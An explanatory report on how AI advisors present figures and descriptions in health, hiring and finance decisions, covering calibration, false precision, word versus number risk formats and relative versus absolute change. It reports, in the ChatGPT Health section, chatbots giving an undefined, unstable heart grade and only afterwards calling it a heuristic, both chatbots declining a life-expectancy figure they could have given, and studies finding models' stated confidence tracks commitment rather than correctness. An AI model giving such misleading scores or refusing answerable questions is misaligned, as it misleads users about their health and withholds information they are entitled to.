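# Numbers or Descriptions in AI Advice on Medical, Hiring and Financial Decisions

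## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about which treatment to take, whom to hire and how to save. In this report, an advisor is an assistant that a person consults about a decision, and a human adviser is a doctor, recruiter or financial planner in the same role. Most such decisions depend on several factors. A measured factor comes with a figure, such as a price or a survival time, while an unmeasured factor comes only with a description. The advisor has to present each factor in some format (a figure, a range, a word, a chart, a story), and the format can affect what the user understands and chooses.

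Suppose a patient with terminal cancer asks an advisor to compare two treatments. In trials, patients lived for a median of 14 months on treatment A and 11 months on treatment B. Treatment A requires a weekly infusion in hospital, followed each time by days of nausea. Treatment B is a tablet taken at home, and on most days the patient can cook, walk and see friends. A research summary from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, uses the same conflict as an example of a lopsided choice, because life expectancy is easier to put into numbers than quality of life.

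The advisor could give the months as numbers and describe daily life in a sentence. The patient can then easily subtract 11 months from 14 but can't make a similar calculation for daily life. The advisor could instead drop the months and write that people live "somewhat longer" on A, but then the patient cannot tell three months from three years. It could also score daily life, giving A 4 out of 10 and B 8 out of 10, but the patient could reasonably ask who set those scores. Or it could tell the story of one patient on B who danced at a daughter's wedding, which is vivid but may be quite unusual. None of these formats is neutral, and neither is leaving a factor out, since the patient will then decide on whatever remains. The advisor has to choose a format, and some are better than others.

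### How many people ask

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons; 22% look for information about treatments and 15% want help deciding whether to see a doctor. Nearly all the health users found the answers at least somewhat helpful. In a separate survey, Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of the AI's answers.

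The shares are lower for financial advice. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that 18% of US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI tools. Only three-quarters of adults sought any guidance, so that comes to 13 or 14% of all adults. No more than three in ten have even some confidence in AI's financial expertise, so a fair number of people must be consulting a source they partly distrust. The absolute numbers are still large. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar topics.

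AI advice in hiring is harder to count. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting. Much of that use is sorting CVs and booking interviews, which is not advice, although some tools match candidates to jobs. Such a survey may also miss a manager who pastes two CVs into a chatbot.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people asked what they themselves should do. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers and 11% about personal finance. The count covers only Claude's users and leaves out general questions, such as how a drug works, so it understates how often people use a figure from an advisor to make a decision.

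### Three kinds of number

Outcome probabilities, scores and statements of confidence can look identical on a screen but mean different things, so they need more explanation than a price or a dose in milligrams.

An outcome probability is the chance that an event happens to people like the user, for example, "Of 100 people with your diagnosis who take treatment A, about 55 are alive after a year." The median of 14 months also expresses an outcome probability, since half the patients lived longer than that and half died sooner, but it is easy to misread as a forecast for one person. Someone also has to decide whether "people like the user" means patients of the same age, patients at the same stage, or everyone in the trial.

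A score is a number or grade made to sum up several things at once. For The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, a columnist connected ten years of readings to an early version of ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and asked for a simple grade. ChatGPT gave the columnist's heart an F, then a D once it also had the medical records. The columnist's doctor disagreed, and said the risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The bad grade was based largely on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that those estimates are too low by 13% on average.

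ChatGPT declined to estimate the age at which the columnist might die, but it was willing to grade the columnist's heart from the same data. A grade commits the advisor to much less than an estimated age does, because an F doesn't predict a particular event by a particular date, so nothing that happens later can prove it wrong.

Stated confidence is how sure the advisor says it is that its answer is right, as in "I am 80% sure that your insurer covers treatment B." The patient could check the insurer's coverage with a phone call, but no one can find out in advance whether the patient will be among the 55 in 100 who survive the year. One sentence can contain both kinds of number. An advisor might be 95% sure that one-year survival is about 55 in 100 because several large trials agree, or only 60% sure because it found a single small one. A user who reads only "55%" cannot tell which is the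 case.

### Two reasons why a factor has no number

Sometimes a factor has no figure because nobody has measured it, although somebody could. Researchers could count how many days a month patients on treatment B spend in bed and how many patients still work after half a year. Chicago Booth's hiring example compares one candidate's grade average with another's relevant work experience. An employer could check its records to see how earlier recruits with such experience performed.

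Other factors have no figure because they are matters of value, and people have not agreed on a unit for them. A larger trial would not settle how much three more months of life are worth compared with eating dinner at home.

Health economists do have a candidate for a unit, the quality-adjusted life year. It multiplies time alive by a weight, usually between 0 (no better than death) and 1 (full health). Give a month on treatment A a weight of 0.6 and a month on B a weight of 0.9, and the totals are:

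- A: 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 quality-adjusted months
- B: 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 quality-adjusted months

B has the higher total. If the weight for A is raised to 0.8, A's total becomes 11.2, which is higher than B's. The totals are equal when a month on A is worth 11/14, or about 79%, of a month on B. Economists usually take such weights from surveys, which makes sense for a health service that has one budget to spend on everybody. But one patient may put the ratio at 50% and another at 95%, and neither is mistaken. The calculation can show patients that the choice depends on this ratio, but it can't determine what the ratio should be for them.

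If a factor can be measured, the advisor should look for the figure, then for a close substitute, and if it finds neither, tell the user that nobody seems to have measured it. If the factor is a matter of value, the advisor can describe it concretely and ask the user how much it matters, because a number from the advisor would present somebody else's preference as a fact. The opposite error, treating a measurable factor as a matter of value, is equally possible, and a cautious system is perhaps more prone to it. For example, it might tell a patient that "only you can know how bad the nausea will be" when trials have recorded how many patients had it and for how long.

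Many factors combine something anyone can count with a judgment of its worth. For example, "daily life on treatment B" includes both the number of hours spent in hospital and how much those hours matter to this patient.

### Calibration, natural frequency, false precision, steering

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities an advisor states and how often its statements turn out true. If an advisor makes 100 statements at 70% probability, about 70 should be true. The advisor is overconfident if only 50 are true and underconfident if 90 are. Under perfect calibration, a share *p* of the statements made with probability *p* is true, for every value of *p*. Small samples can depart from this by chance. Even for a calibrated advisor, the number of true statements in a batch of 100 independent ones made at 70% will fall between roughly 61 and 79 about 95% of the time, so a handful of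 answers is too few to judge an advisor's calibration.

Calibration applies to outcome probabilities and to stated confidence. It applies to a heart grade only once someone ties the grade to an event, for instance by showing how many people with an F have a heart attack within ten years. Calibration is not enough by itself. If 55 in 100 patients survive the year, an advisor that tells every patient "55%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the fittest patients from the frailest.

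A natural frequency gives a probability as a count of people, such as 3 in 100 instead of 3% or 0.03. Its most obvious advantage is that the writer has to say what is being counted. A patient can take "a 30% chance of nausea" to mean nausea on 30% of days, but "30 in 100 patients have nausea at some point" makes clear that the 30 are patients.

False precision means giving a figure more exact than the evidence supports. It usually takes the form of decimal places, but a single letter grade can also be too exact. When the columnist repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the heart grade, the answer ranged from F to B, four of the five grades on the scale. (OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings and was working on stability before a wider release. Claude, given the same request repeatedly, moved between C and B-.) OpenAI's own demonstration of its finance feature contains a milder case. ChatGPT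 draws up a savings plan and totals it at "~$705/month", but the ranges it gives earlier for the five items add up to between $520 and $900, so the total should have been "somewhere between $500 and $900".

Steering means shifting a user's choice through presentation, intentionally or not, while the information stays the same. For example, an advisor can write that patients live "14 months instead of 11" on treatment A, or "three months longer than the 11 months on B". The patient can work out either sentence from the other. If 60 in 100 patients choose A after reading one sentence, but only 45 in 100 comparable patients do after reading the other, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, then the format has steered them.

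The condition that the information stays the same is strict. An advisor that replaces "14 months instead of 11" with "somewhat longer" has changed the format but also withheld the size of the difference, so a patient who then chooses differently may be reacting sensibly to knowing less. Steering matters because the user cannot easily notice it. Anthropic lists preserving the user's autonomy as one mark of good guidance, and calls that principle more nuanced than avoiding flattery, which its researchers already measure.

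### Numbers inform, or numbers crowd out

Two positions compete over what the advisor in the cancer case should do.

Some people think AI advisors should use numbers because descriptions can mislead. "Likely", "rare" and "somewhat longer" mean different things to different readers, and the writer rarely learns which meaning a reader took. A patient who would accept weekly infusions to live three more years, but not three more months, needs the figure. Numbers also make the advisor accountable. Someone can check whether about 70 of 100 statements made with 70% confidence were true, but "there is a good chance" is hard to prove wrong. People who hold this view think an advisor who lacks a figure should look for one. They also suspect, with some justification, that vague language lets an advisor pressure the user without being noticed.

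On the other view, numbers draw attention away from what matters. People can compare 14 months with 11 instantly, so they give the months weight because they are easy to compare, even if the patient cares more about something else. Linda Chang and colleagues, whose experiments Chicago Booth summarises, call this quantification fixation, a tendency to favour whichever option is better on the factor shown as a number. On this account, even an accurate figure can make a decision worse. The researchers advise doctors and others who present options to stress the size of whatever they cannot quantify.

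That advice is hard to apply because somebody has to decide how much emphasis is enough. An advisor that describes the comforts of treatment B at length, to make up for A's three months, may steer the patient toward B.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about whether a user understands a single factor and the other is about how a user weighs several. Telling a patient "14 months instead of 11" could improve their understanding of survival but distort their choice between the treatments, and this would count as a success in an experiment that tested only comprehension. The views do conflict in cases where one factor has a trustworthy figure and a competing factor has none. Withholding the survival figure would be hard to defend to a patient who later learned of it, so the practical dispute is mostly about what the advisor should present alongside it.

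## Deciding whether there is a number worth giving

An advisor can put a survival figure from a trial and a grade it has just made up into the same answer, and both will look like facts. So before it thinks about wording, it has to decide whether it has a figure worth giving. Four checks help, in this order:

1. Where does the figure come from?
2. Did anyone measure it on people like this user?
3. Does the same question yield the same figure again?
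4. How many digits does the evidence support?

The order of the checks matters because a figure that fails an earlier check is not worth giving, even if it passes a later one. For example, an invented score is still invented after it is rounded.

### Source, people and repetition

The best source for a number is a measured frequency, which researchers get by following a group and counting how many people had the event. A validated calculator is next best. It estimates the probability of an outcome from several facts about a person, using a formula tested against other people's later outcomes. The model's own estimate ranks third. It may draw on a great deal of reading, but it usually has no test record. An invented score is the weakest, because it doesn't refer to an event that anyone could count.

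A calculator's appearance is a poor guide to its quality. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, describe a 55-year-old woman who consults two websites about her chance of breast cancer in the next ten years. One returns 2.1% and the other 5.05399%. The sites may use different facts about her, or one may be bad, and the extra digits don't show which is the case. An advisor that finds both should check whether anyone has tested them. If both performed well, it should report the disagreement.

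Even a respected calculator can give a probability without showing how uncertain it is. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2018) examined the US National Cancer Institute's breast cancer tool, which computes a woman's probability of the disease from eight facts about her and her family. The 1989 research article behind the tool gave 95% intervals for two example women, and one interval was much wider than the other. The tool gave only a single probability. Manski reports that one set of clinical guidelines recommended routine screening below a five-year risk of 1.7% and preventive treatment above it. A woman who gets 1.8% is above the threshold for treatment, but neither she nor her doctor can see whether the estimate is precise enough to place her there.

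The second check is whether the figure comes from people like the person asking. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for applying a result to new cases on assumptions that nobody can defend. Suppose the trial that found a median survival of 14 months enrolled nobody over 75, and the patient asking is 81. The advisor can still give the 14-month figure if it explains that the figure describes younger patients and that it found none for people in their eighties. A mismatch like this is usually a reason to change how the figure is described, and only sometimes a reason to leave it out.

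The easiest check is for the advisor to answer the same question several times from scratch before it shows the user anything. If the answers vary widely, the advisor shouldn't give any one of them alone. Agreement proves much less, because a bad calculator will return the same figure, such as 5.05399%, every time.

### The ChatGPT Health grades

The heart grades that ChatGPT gave Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler in January 2026 failed all four checks. Fowler gave 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) had announced that month as a dedicated place to connect health data and apps. According to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health*, he asked for an A-to-F score for ten years of cardiovascular health, with component scores and a verdict on longevity.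 He did not say what an A or an F meant.

When Fowler objected to the F, ChatGPT described the grades as a "blunt, heuristic readout" of data from the watch. That is a fair description of an invented score, but ChatGPT offered it only after giving the score. Once Fowler had connected the medical records, ChatGPT also had weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. Heart-risk calculators commonly use blood pressure and cholesterol, yet the resulting D still relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max. Manski describes a similar habit among researchers who cannot credibly estimate the quantity that matters and so estimate a different one that they can. ChatGPT had no record of how people with such watch readings fared, so it graded the decade of readings it had.

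An advisor that doesn't know a user's age and sex can hardly say which people are like that user, and ChatGPT lost track of the columnist Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs between conversations. Even comparing Fowler's data with earlier data from Fowler was doubtful, because Fowler's resting heart rate jumped whenever a new watch arrived, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who reviewed ChatGPT's analysis and called it baseless, said that analyzing such data requires a dedicated model that links it to people's eventual health.

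When the question was repeated, ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B and Claude's from C to B-. OpenAI could not reproduce ChatGPT's swings, but said it might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't help a user who asks once and gets the F. Topol objected that such randomness could frighten healthy people and reassure sick ones. Claude's grades varied less, but it gave the watch's VO2 max estimate a D+ without questioning the estimate enough, so it may have been steadier partly because it made the same mistake each time.

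*Digits.* Answers that scattered so widely ruled out only an A, so the evidence did not support even one letter.

Both companies also said that their products don't provide diagnoses and can't replace a doctor, and that the health features were at an early stage. Anthropic added that Claude can offer only general context for health data. Those limits are reasonable, but an F for heart health is hard to read as general context. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began offering its health feature to adults across the US. Because Fowler tested the earlier version, the grades are evidence of what can go wrong but don't establish how the current product behaves.

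### What a model's stated confidence measures

Where no study or calculator exists, an advisor may give its own estimate and a number for how confident it is. The confidence number is useful only if it tends to be higher when the advisor is right.

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without knowing that there will be a second step. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran could then test whether the rating better predicts that the answer is correct or that the model will pass it on.

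The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless rating scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Confidence ratings on a 0-to-100 scale scored between 0.51 and 0.68 for four models that answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without first reasoning at length. One model rated its confidence at 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set. Kumaran also tested the probabilities that the models internally assigned to the answer options, which chatbot users don't normally see, and these scored between 0.62 and 0.80 on the same questions.

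The ratings predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. In the median case, the 0-to-100 rating scored 0.20 higher for the decision than for correctness, while the internal probabilities showed almost no such gap. Kumaran considers whether the gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer rated below some threshold. The rating would then predict the decision very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed from the ratings whatever they shared with the internal probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models on four sets of questions. So "I am 90% sure" from such a model mostly indicates that it will stick to its answer.

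The way an advisor has to express doubt can also affect how often it claims false certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on short logic puzzles. For example, suppose a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue one? The clues don't settle it, and the model should say so. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it could write "is" or "might be", in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, even though any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. This was one model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the paper cites other studies in which size and reasoning reduce overconfidence.

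Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suspect that merely seeing a claim raises a model's confidence in it when the model has little information about the subject. For example, a model might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. To correct for this, they have the model rate rival answers too, and divide each rating by the total if the total exceeds 100%. Here, each 60% becomes 60/120, or 50%. They then average the corrected rating with how often the model repeats the answer when asked again. This average was better calibrated than the best alternative they tried, and it did better with 10 calls to the model than repetition alone did with 100. Repetition is a useful measure of confidence, but on its own it misses errors that a model makes consistently.

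None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Until a developer has tested whether they do, it is better for an AI advisor to give the reason for its confidence than to give a percentage. A user or a doctor can check a reason such as "Three large trials agree" or "I found one study of 40 people."

### How many digits

False precision has drawbacks even when the figure is sound. Witteman and colleagues sent 3,422 US adults to a mock website for estimating their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The site gave each person a randomly assigned figure of about 2%, with up to three decimals. Participants rated how believable the figure was, then spent about ten minutes on an unrelated survey before a surprise request to recall it.

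| Figure shown | Found it highly believable | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it to within half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.9% or 2.1% | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 1.87% or 2.13% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 1.867% or 2.133% | 42% | 43% | 94% |

Exact recall was bound to fall, since four digits are harder to remember than one. Decimals also slightly increased the number of people who forgot even the rough size of the risk, which is more surprising. The effects on belief and rough recall are small, the risk was imaginary, and all the figures were close to 2%. When participants saw two versions side by side, 80% found them equally believable. Still, the decimals had no clear benefit to offset these drawbacks, and the researchers recommend whole numbers unless a decimal is needed to show a difference.

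Other experiments found that precise figures impress people. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) asked 187 undergraduates to read other people's answers to ten questions and judge how confident each person was. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that someone who gave an answer such as "2,611 miles" seemed more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed prices with the help of suggestions from an audience, then chose whom to consult in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested figures like $63 to those who had suggested figures like $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan can add digits to seem expert.

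These results seem to conflict with the kidney cancer study, in which decimals made a figure slightly less believable. One possible reason is who supplies the number. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive, either $30 or $29.75, and asked what the shop had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the price across several shops, the gaps were about the same ($7.60 and $8.10). Zhang and Schwarz suggest that listeners assume a person has chosen the level of detail for a reason, but don't assume this of a program. The same explanation may apply to Witteman's kidney cancer study, because its risk calculators were also programs.

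An AI advisor is a program that converses like a person, so users might treat its numbers as they would a program's or a person's. People in 2013 had little experience of software that explains itself in paragraphs, so their indifference to extra digits may not hold for users of an AI advisor. It is safer to assume that some users will take extra digits as a sign of knowledge.

Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for the wider habit of reporting exact predictions and estimates that the data and assumptions cannot support. Many experts defend this habit by saying that their audience wants it. Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman objecting at a 1988 conference: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski finds little evidence that people in general cannot cope with uncertainty, though some dislike some kinds of it and people vary a lot. A single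 figure makes a decision simpler, but it may also lead to a worse decision.

The best evidence against an advisor rounding heavily, or using words instead of numbers, comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015, rounded them as if the forecasters had been allowed only a few categories, and calculated how much accuracy was lost. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better.

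With only two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", the average score was 31% worse. With three it was 12% worse, and with seven equal categories it was 2% worse. The loss varied widely with skill. With seven categories, scores were 0.5% worse for untrained people working alone, but for "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers, they were 40% worse on average and 10% worse on the median question.

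The arithmetic explains much of this. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Rounding adds the second term. With seven equal categories, a correct forecast of 55% moves to 50%, which adds 0.0025 to an expected score of 0.2475, an increase of 1%. A correct forecast of 2% moves to about 7%, which adds 0.0026 to an expected score of 0.0196, an increase of 13%. Coarse rounding therefore has the largest proportional effect on the scores of good forecasters who are justifiably confident that something will or won't happen. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that using categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

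The study gives little reason to avoid rounding to whole percentages. Its seven categories are each about 14 percentage points wide, the forecasters gave a multiple of five about three-quarters of the time, and nothing in it supports a figure like 5.05399%. The forecasters were volunteers answering questions about politics over a few months, so the exact losses from rounding may not apply to medicine. But there too, the right amount of rounding depends on the track record of whoever produced the figure. An advisor that has shown it can tell 2% from 7% should not write "unlikely" for both. Small risks need particular care because 0.4% rounds to zero, which is falsely reassuring. Writing "4 in 1,000" avoids this without using a decimal.

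Rounding is also a poor way to express doubt. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, imagines guessing a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. It feels more modest to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely", but a listener may not realise that 10% is meant roughly. Lewis would keep the 12% and say how firm it is. This works well for an advisor if the 12% has a source. If the advisor produced it on the spot and might say 25% on the next attempt, it is more honest to give the range of attempts.

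### Thirteen patients in a hundred

Suppose a study followed 100 patients on treatment B who were similar to the user in age and stage of disease, and 13 of them needed hospital care for a side effect. The figure has a good source, concerns the right people and will be the same tomorrow. The AI still has to decide how precisely to state it.

The true rate among all such patients could differ from 13% because another 100 patients would have had different luck. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result:

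|0.13 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100)

The square root is the typical size of chance variation in a sample of 100, and the factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. Solving for *p* gives a range of 7.8% to 21.0%.

An advisor may say: "In a study of 100 patients much like you, 13 needed hospital care for a side effect. The study was small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to 21 in 100." Giving the 13 is legitimate because it is a count of what happened. "Your risk is 13%" is too exact, and "13.0%" is worse. Estimating a rate near 13% to within half a percentage point would take about 17,000 patients, and justifying the first decimal place would take about 1.7 million.

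Giving the interval also helps keep the user from drawing comparisons that the study can't support. If 17 of 100 similar patients on treatment A needed hospital care, compared with 13 of 100 on treatment B, the difference is 4 in 100 in favour of B. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 6 in 100 in favour of A to 14 in 100 in favour of B, so the advisor should say that the study doesn't show which treatment is safer.

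Adding a range doesn't seem to make a risk much harder to remember. A review of research on personalised cancer risks, *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, includes a study in which people recalled their risk equally well whether they had seen a single figure, a range, or both. But Witteman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a range written in text made a risk feel larger than a single figure did. Giving both the 13 and the range is a sensible compromise, and close to what Manski suggests for official forecasts. The range accounts only for chance, so if the patients in the study were fitter than the user, the true risk may lie outside it, and the advisor has to say so in words.

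### When to refuse a score, and what to offer instead

An advisor should decline to give a score when it can't name the event the score predicts, or when its answers to the same question vary enough to change what the user would do. Both reasons apply to Fowler's grade, and the first would apply to many candidate match scores in hiring. A retirement simulation at least predicts a specific event, that the money will last, although the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

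An advisor that has refused to give a heart grade may still be able to give one later. The European Food Safety Authority has faced the same demand from officials who want to hear that a product is "safe" or "not safe" rather than a probability. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* says that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that scientists can give a plain verdict once someone has defined that level. Similarly, if the user and the advisor agree that an A means a ten-year heart attack risk below, say, 5%, and a validated calculator estimates the risk, the letter is shorthand for an outcome probability.

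Without such a definition, saying only "I can't grade that" doesn't help the user, and Fowler's question, "How am I doing?", was reasonable. It would be better for the assistant to ask for any missing inputs, run the blood pressure and cholesterol readings through a validated calculator, and report the result as a count of people. It would also mention the low VO2 max reading, and add that such estimates run low and that changing watches disrupts the heart-rate trend. It could also name the most informative test for the user. Fowler's doctor ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, which neither ChatGPT nor Claude had mentioned.

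Narrower questions also tend to have answers that somebody can check. Fowler found ChatGPT Health useful for plotting readings and for asking how the columnist's activity had changed after having children. MedCity News describes a patient whom a drug trial had rejected because of ulcerative colitis. ChatGPT Health reviewed the patient's records and suggested that the condition was a different, slower form of colitis, which the trial did not exclude. This is a single account from the patient's mother, and the suggestion could have been wrong, but a doctor could check it against the biopsy and the trial's rules. There is no similar way to check whether someone's heart health deserves a D.

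Advisors can also withhold a number worth giving. ChatGPT and Claude both declined to estimate the age at which Fowler might die, but national life tables show how much longer people of Fowler's age and sex tend to live. Either chatbot could have given that figure, with its wide spread, as a fact about the group.

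## Stating a probability in numbers, words or both

An advisor with an outcome probability worth giving can state it in numbers, words or both. If 8 in 100 people who take a drug get a fever, the advisor can write "8 in 100", "8%", "common" or "common (8 in 100)". Numbers are clearly better than words at giving readers roughly the right idea of a risk. It is less clear that numbers alone suit every reader, or that an advisor should describe its own confidence in the same way.

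### What readers take "common" and "rare" to mean

The European Commission's 1998 guidelines define the words that drug leaflets use to describe how often side effects occur. A "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people who take the drug, and a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Most readers think these words mean much higher probabilities.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a short drug leaflet that gave the frequency of side effects either in words like these or in figures, then estimated the chance of getting them. Those who read "common" gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than those who read the figure. For "rare" the gap was about 10 points, which is 100 times the highest risk in the Commission's definition.

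One of these trials involved 120 patients who took statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report that patients who read the word "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, against 8.1% for those who read a number instead. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% with the word and 2.1% with the number.

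People also overestimated risks stated in figures, though by less. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of people who had just read a figure gave the correct probability. Some may have struggled with numbers, and others may have believed their own risk was above average, which a leaflet can't rule out.

People interpret words such as "rare" and "common" too differently for any definition, the Commission's or another, to fit. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. Laypeople took "rare" to mean 10% on average, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%, and those for "common" ranged from 10% to 100%. Other words don't seem to work better for small risks, and there may be no everyday word for a risk of 1 in 5,000. In a study cited by Büchter and colleagues, the phrases people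 rated lowest were "rarely" and "almost never", at 7.5% and 9.9%.

A survey about COVID-19 vaccines shows how one word can hide large differences. In *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, Rosen, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe recruiting 939 US adults online in January 2022 who had not received all their doses. They randomly assigned participants to read either that headache, fatigue and fever were "common" after vaccination or what percentage of people had each. Participants then estimated their own risk.

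| Side effect | Figure shown | Average estimate after the figure | Average estimate after "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 41% | 41% | 45% |
| Fatigue | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Fever | 8% | 15% | 41% |

People who read "common" guessed between 40% and 50% on average each time, which happened to be about right for headache and fatigue but was five times too high for fever. Even for headache, their guesses varied much more than those of people who saw the figure (a standard deviation of 29 points against 17), so many were far too high or far too low.

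The survey also described myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, as either "rare" or "0.001205%". The median estimate was 2% after the word and 0.001% after the figure. The figure prevented a large overestimate, but it is falsely precise. "About 12 in a million" would have given the same information in a form people can picture.

Such errors can affect what patients do and possibly how they feel. In Büchter's trials, people who read figures said they were more likely to take the drug than people who read words. The difference on a six-point scale was 1.45 points when the side effect was very common and 0.39 points when it was rare. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (Smith, Webster and Rubin, 2020), which covered 72 studies, also linked words such as "common" to higher expectations of side effects. Expecting a symptom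 can be enough to produce one, even from a sham pill, which doctors call the nocebo effect.

The evidence is narrow for the number of trials. Two British groups ran all ten trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled. Nearly all the participants only imagined taking the drug, and they answered questions straight after reading. Yang and colleagues found no study directly showing that better leaflets reduced medication errors or harm from medicines. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that figures improve understanding, but it only gives reason to hope that decisions improve too.

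### The same risk in several kinds of figure

An advisor that uses figures still has to choose which ones, and a badly chosen figure can mislead as much as a word can. In 1995, news reports and letters to doctors in the UK warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. As Büchter and colleagues recount, many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The risk had risen by 0.014 percentage points. If it doubled, it went from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000.

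The 100% is a relative change, which compares the new risk with the old one. The 0.014 points are an absolute change, the plain difference between the two:

- relative change = (new risk − old risk) / old risk
- absolute change = new risk − old risk

Suppose a doctor offers the cancer patient a pill to prevent clots. Of 100 similar patients who don't take it, 6 have a clot within a year and 1 has a serious bleed. Of 100 who do take it, 4 have a clot and 2 have a serious bleed. An advisor could accurately report these results in at least five ways.

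| Format | Clots within a year | Serious bleeds within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 6 in 100 without the pill, 4 in 100 with it | 1 in 100 without, 2 in 100 with |
| Absolute change | 2 fewer in 100 | 1 more in 100 |
| Relative change | A third lower | Doubled |
| "1 in so many" | 1 in 17 without, 1 in 25 with | 1 in 100 without, 1 in 50 with |
| People unaffected | 94 in 100 without, 96 in 100 with | 99 in 100 without, 98 in 100 with |

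An advisor can make the same pill look good or bad by giving one effect as a relative change and the other as an absolute change. "It cuts clots by a third, and only 1 more patient in 100 has a serious bleed" makes taking the pill sound like an easy choice. "It doubles serious bleeding and prevents a clot in only 2 patients in 100" makes it sound easy to refuse. The advisor should describe benefits and harms in the same format.

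A relative change also omits the starting risk. A pill that cuts clots by a third could lower the risk from 6 to 4 in 100 or from 6 to 4 in a million. Relative changes are still useful for adapting a result to a particular person. If a patient's risk without the pill is 12 in 100, and the pill lowers it by the same proportion, the risk with the pill is 8 in 100. That is a reduction of 4 in 100, compared with 2 in 100 for an average participant whose risk fell from 6 to 4 in 100. The advisor can do this calculation itself and report the patient's risk with and without the pill.

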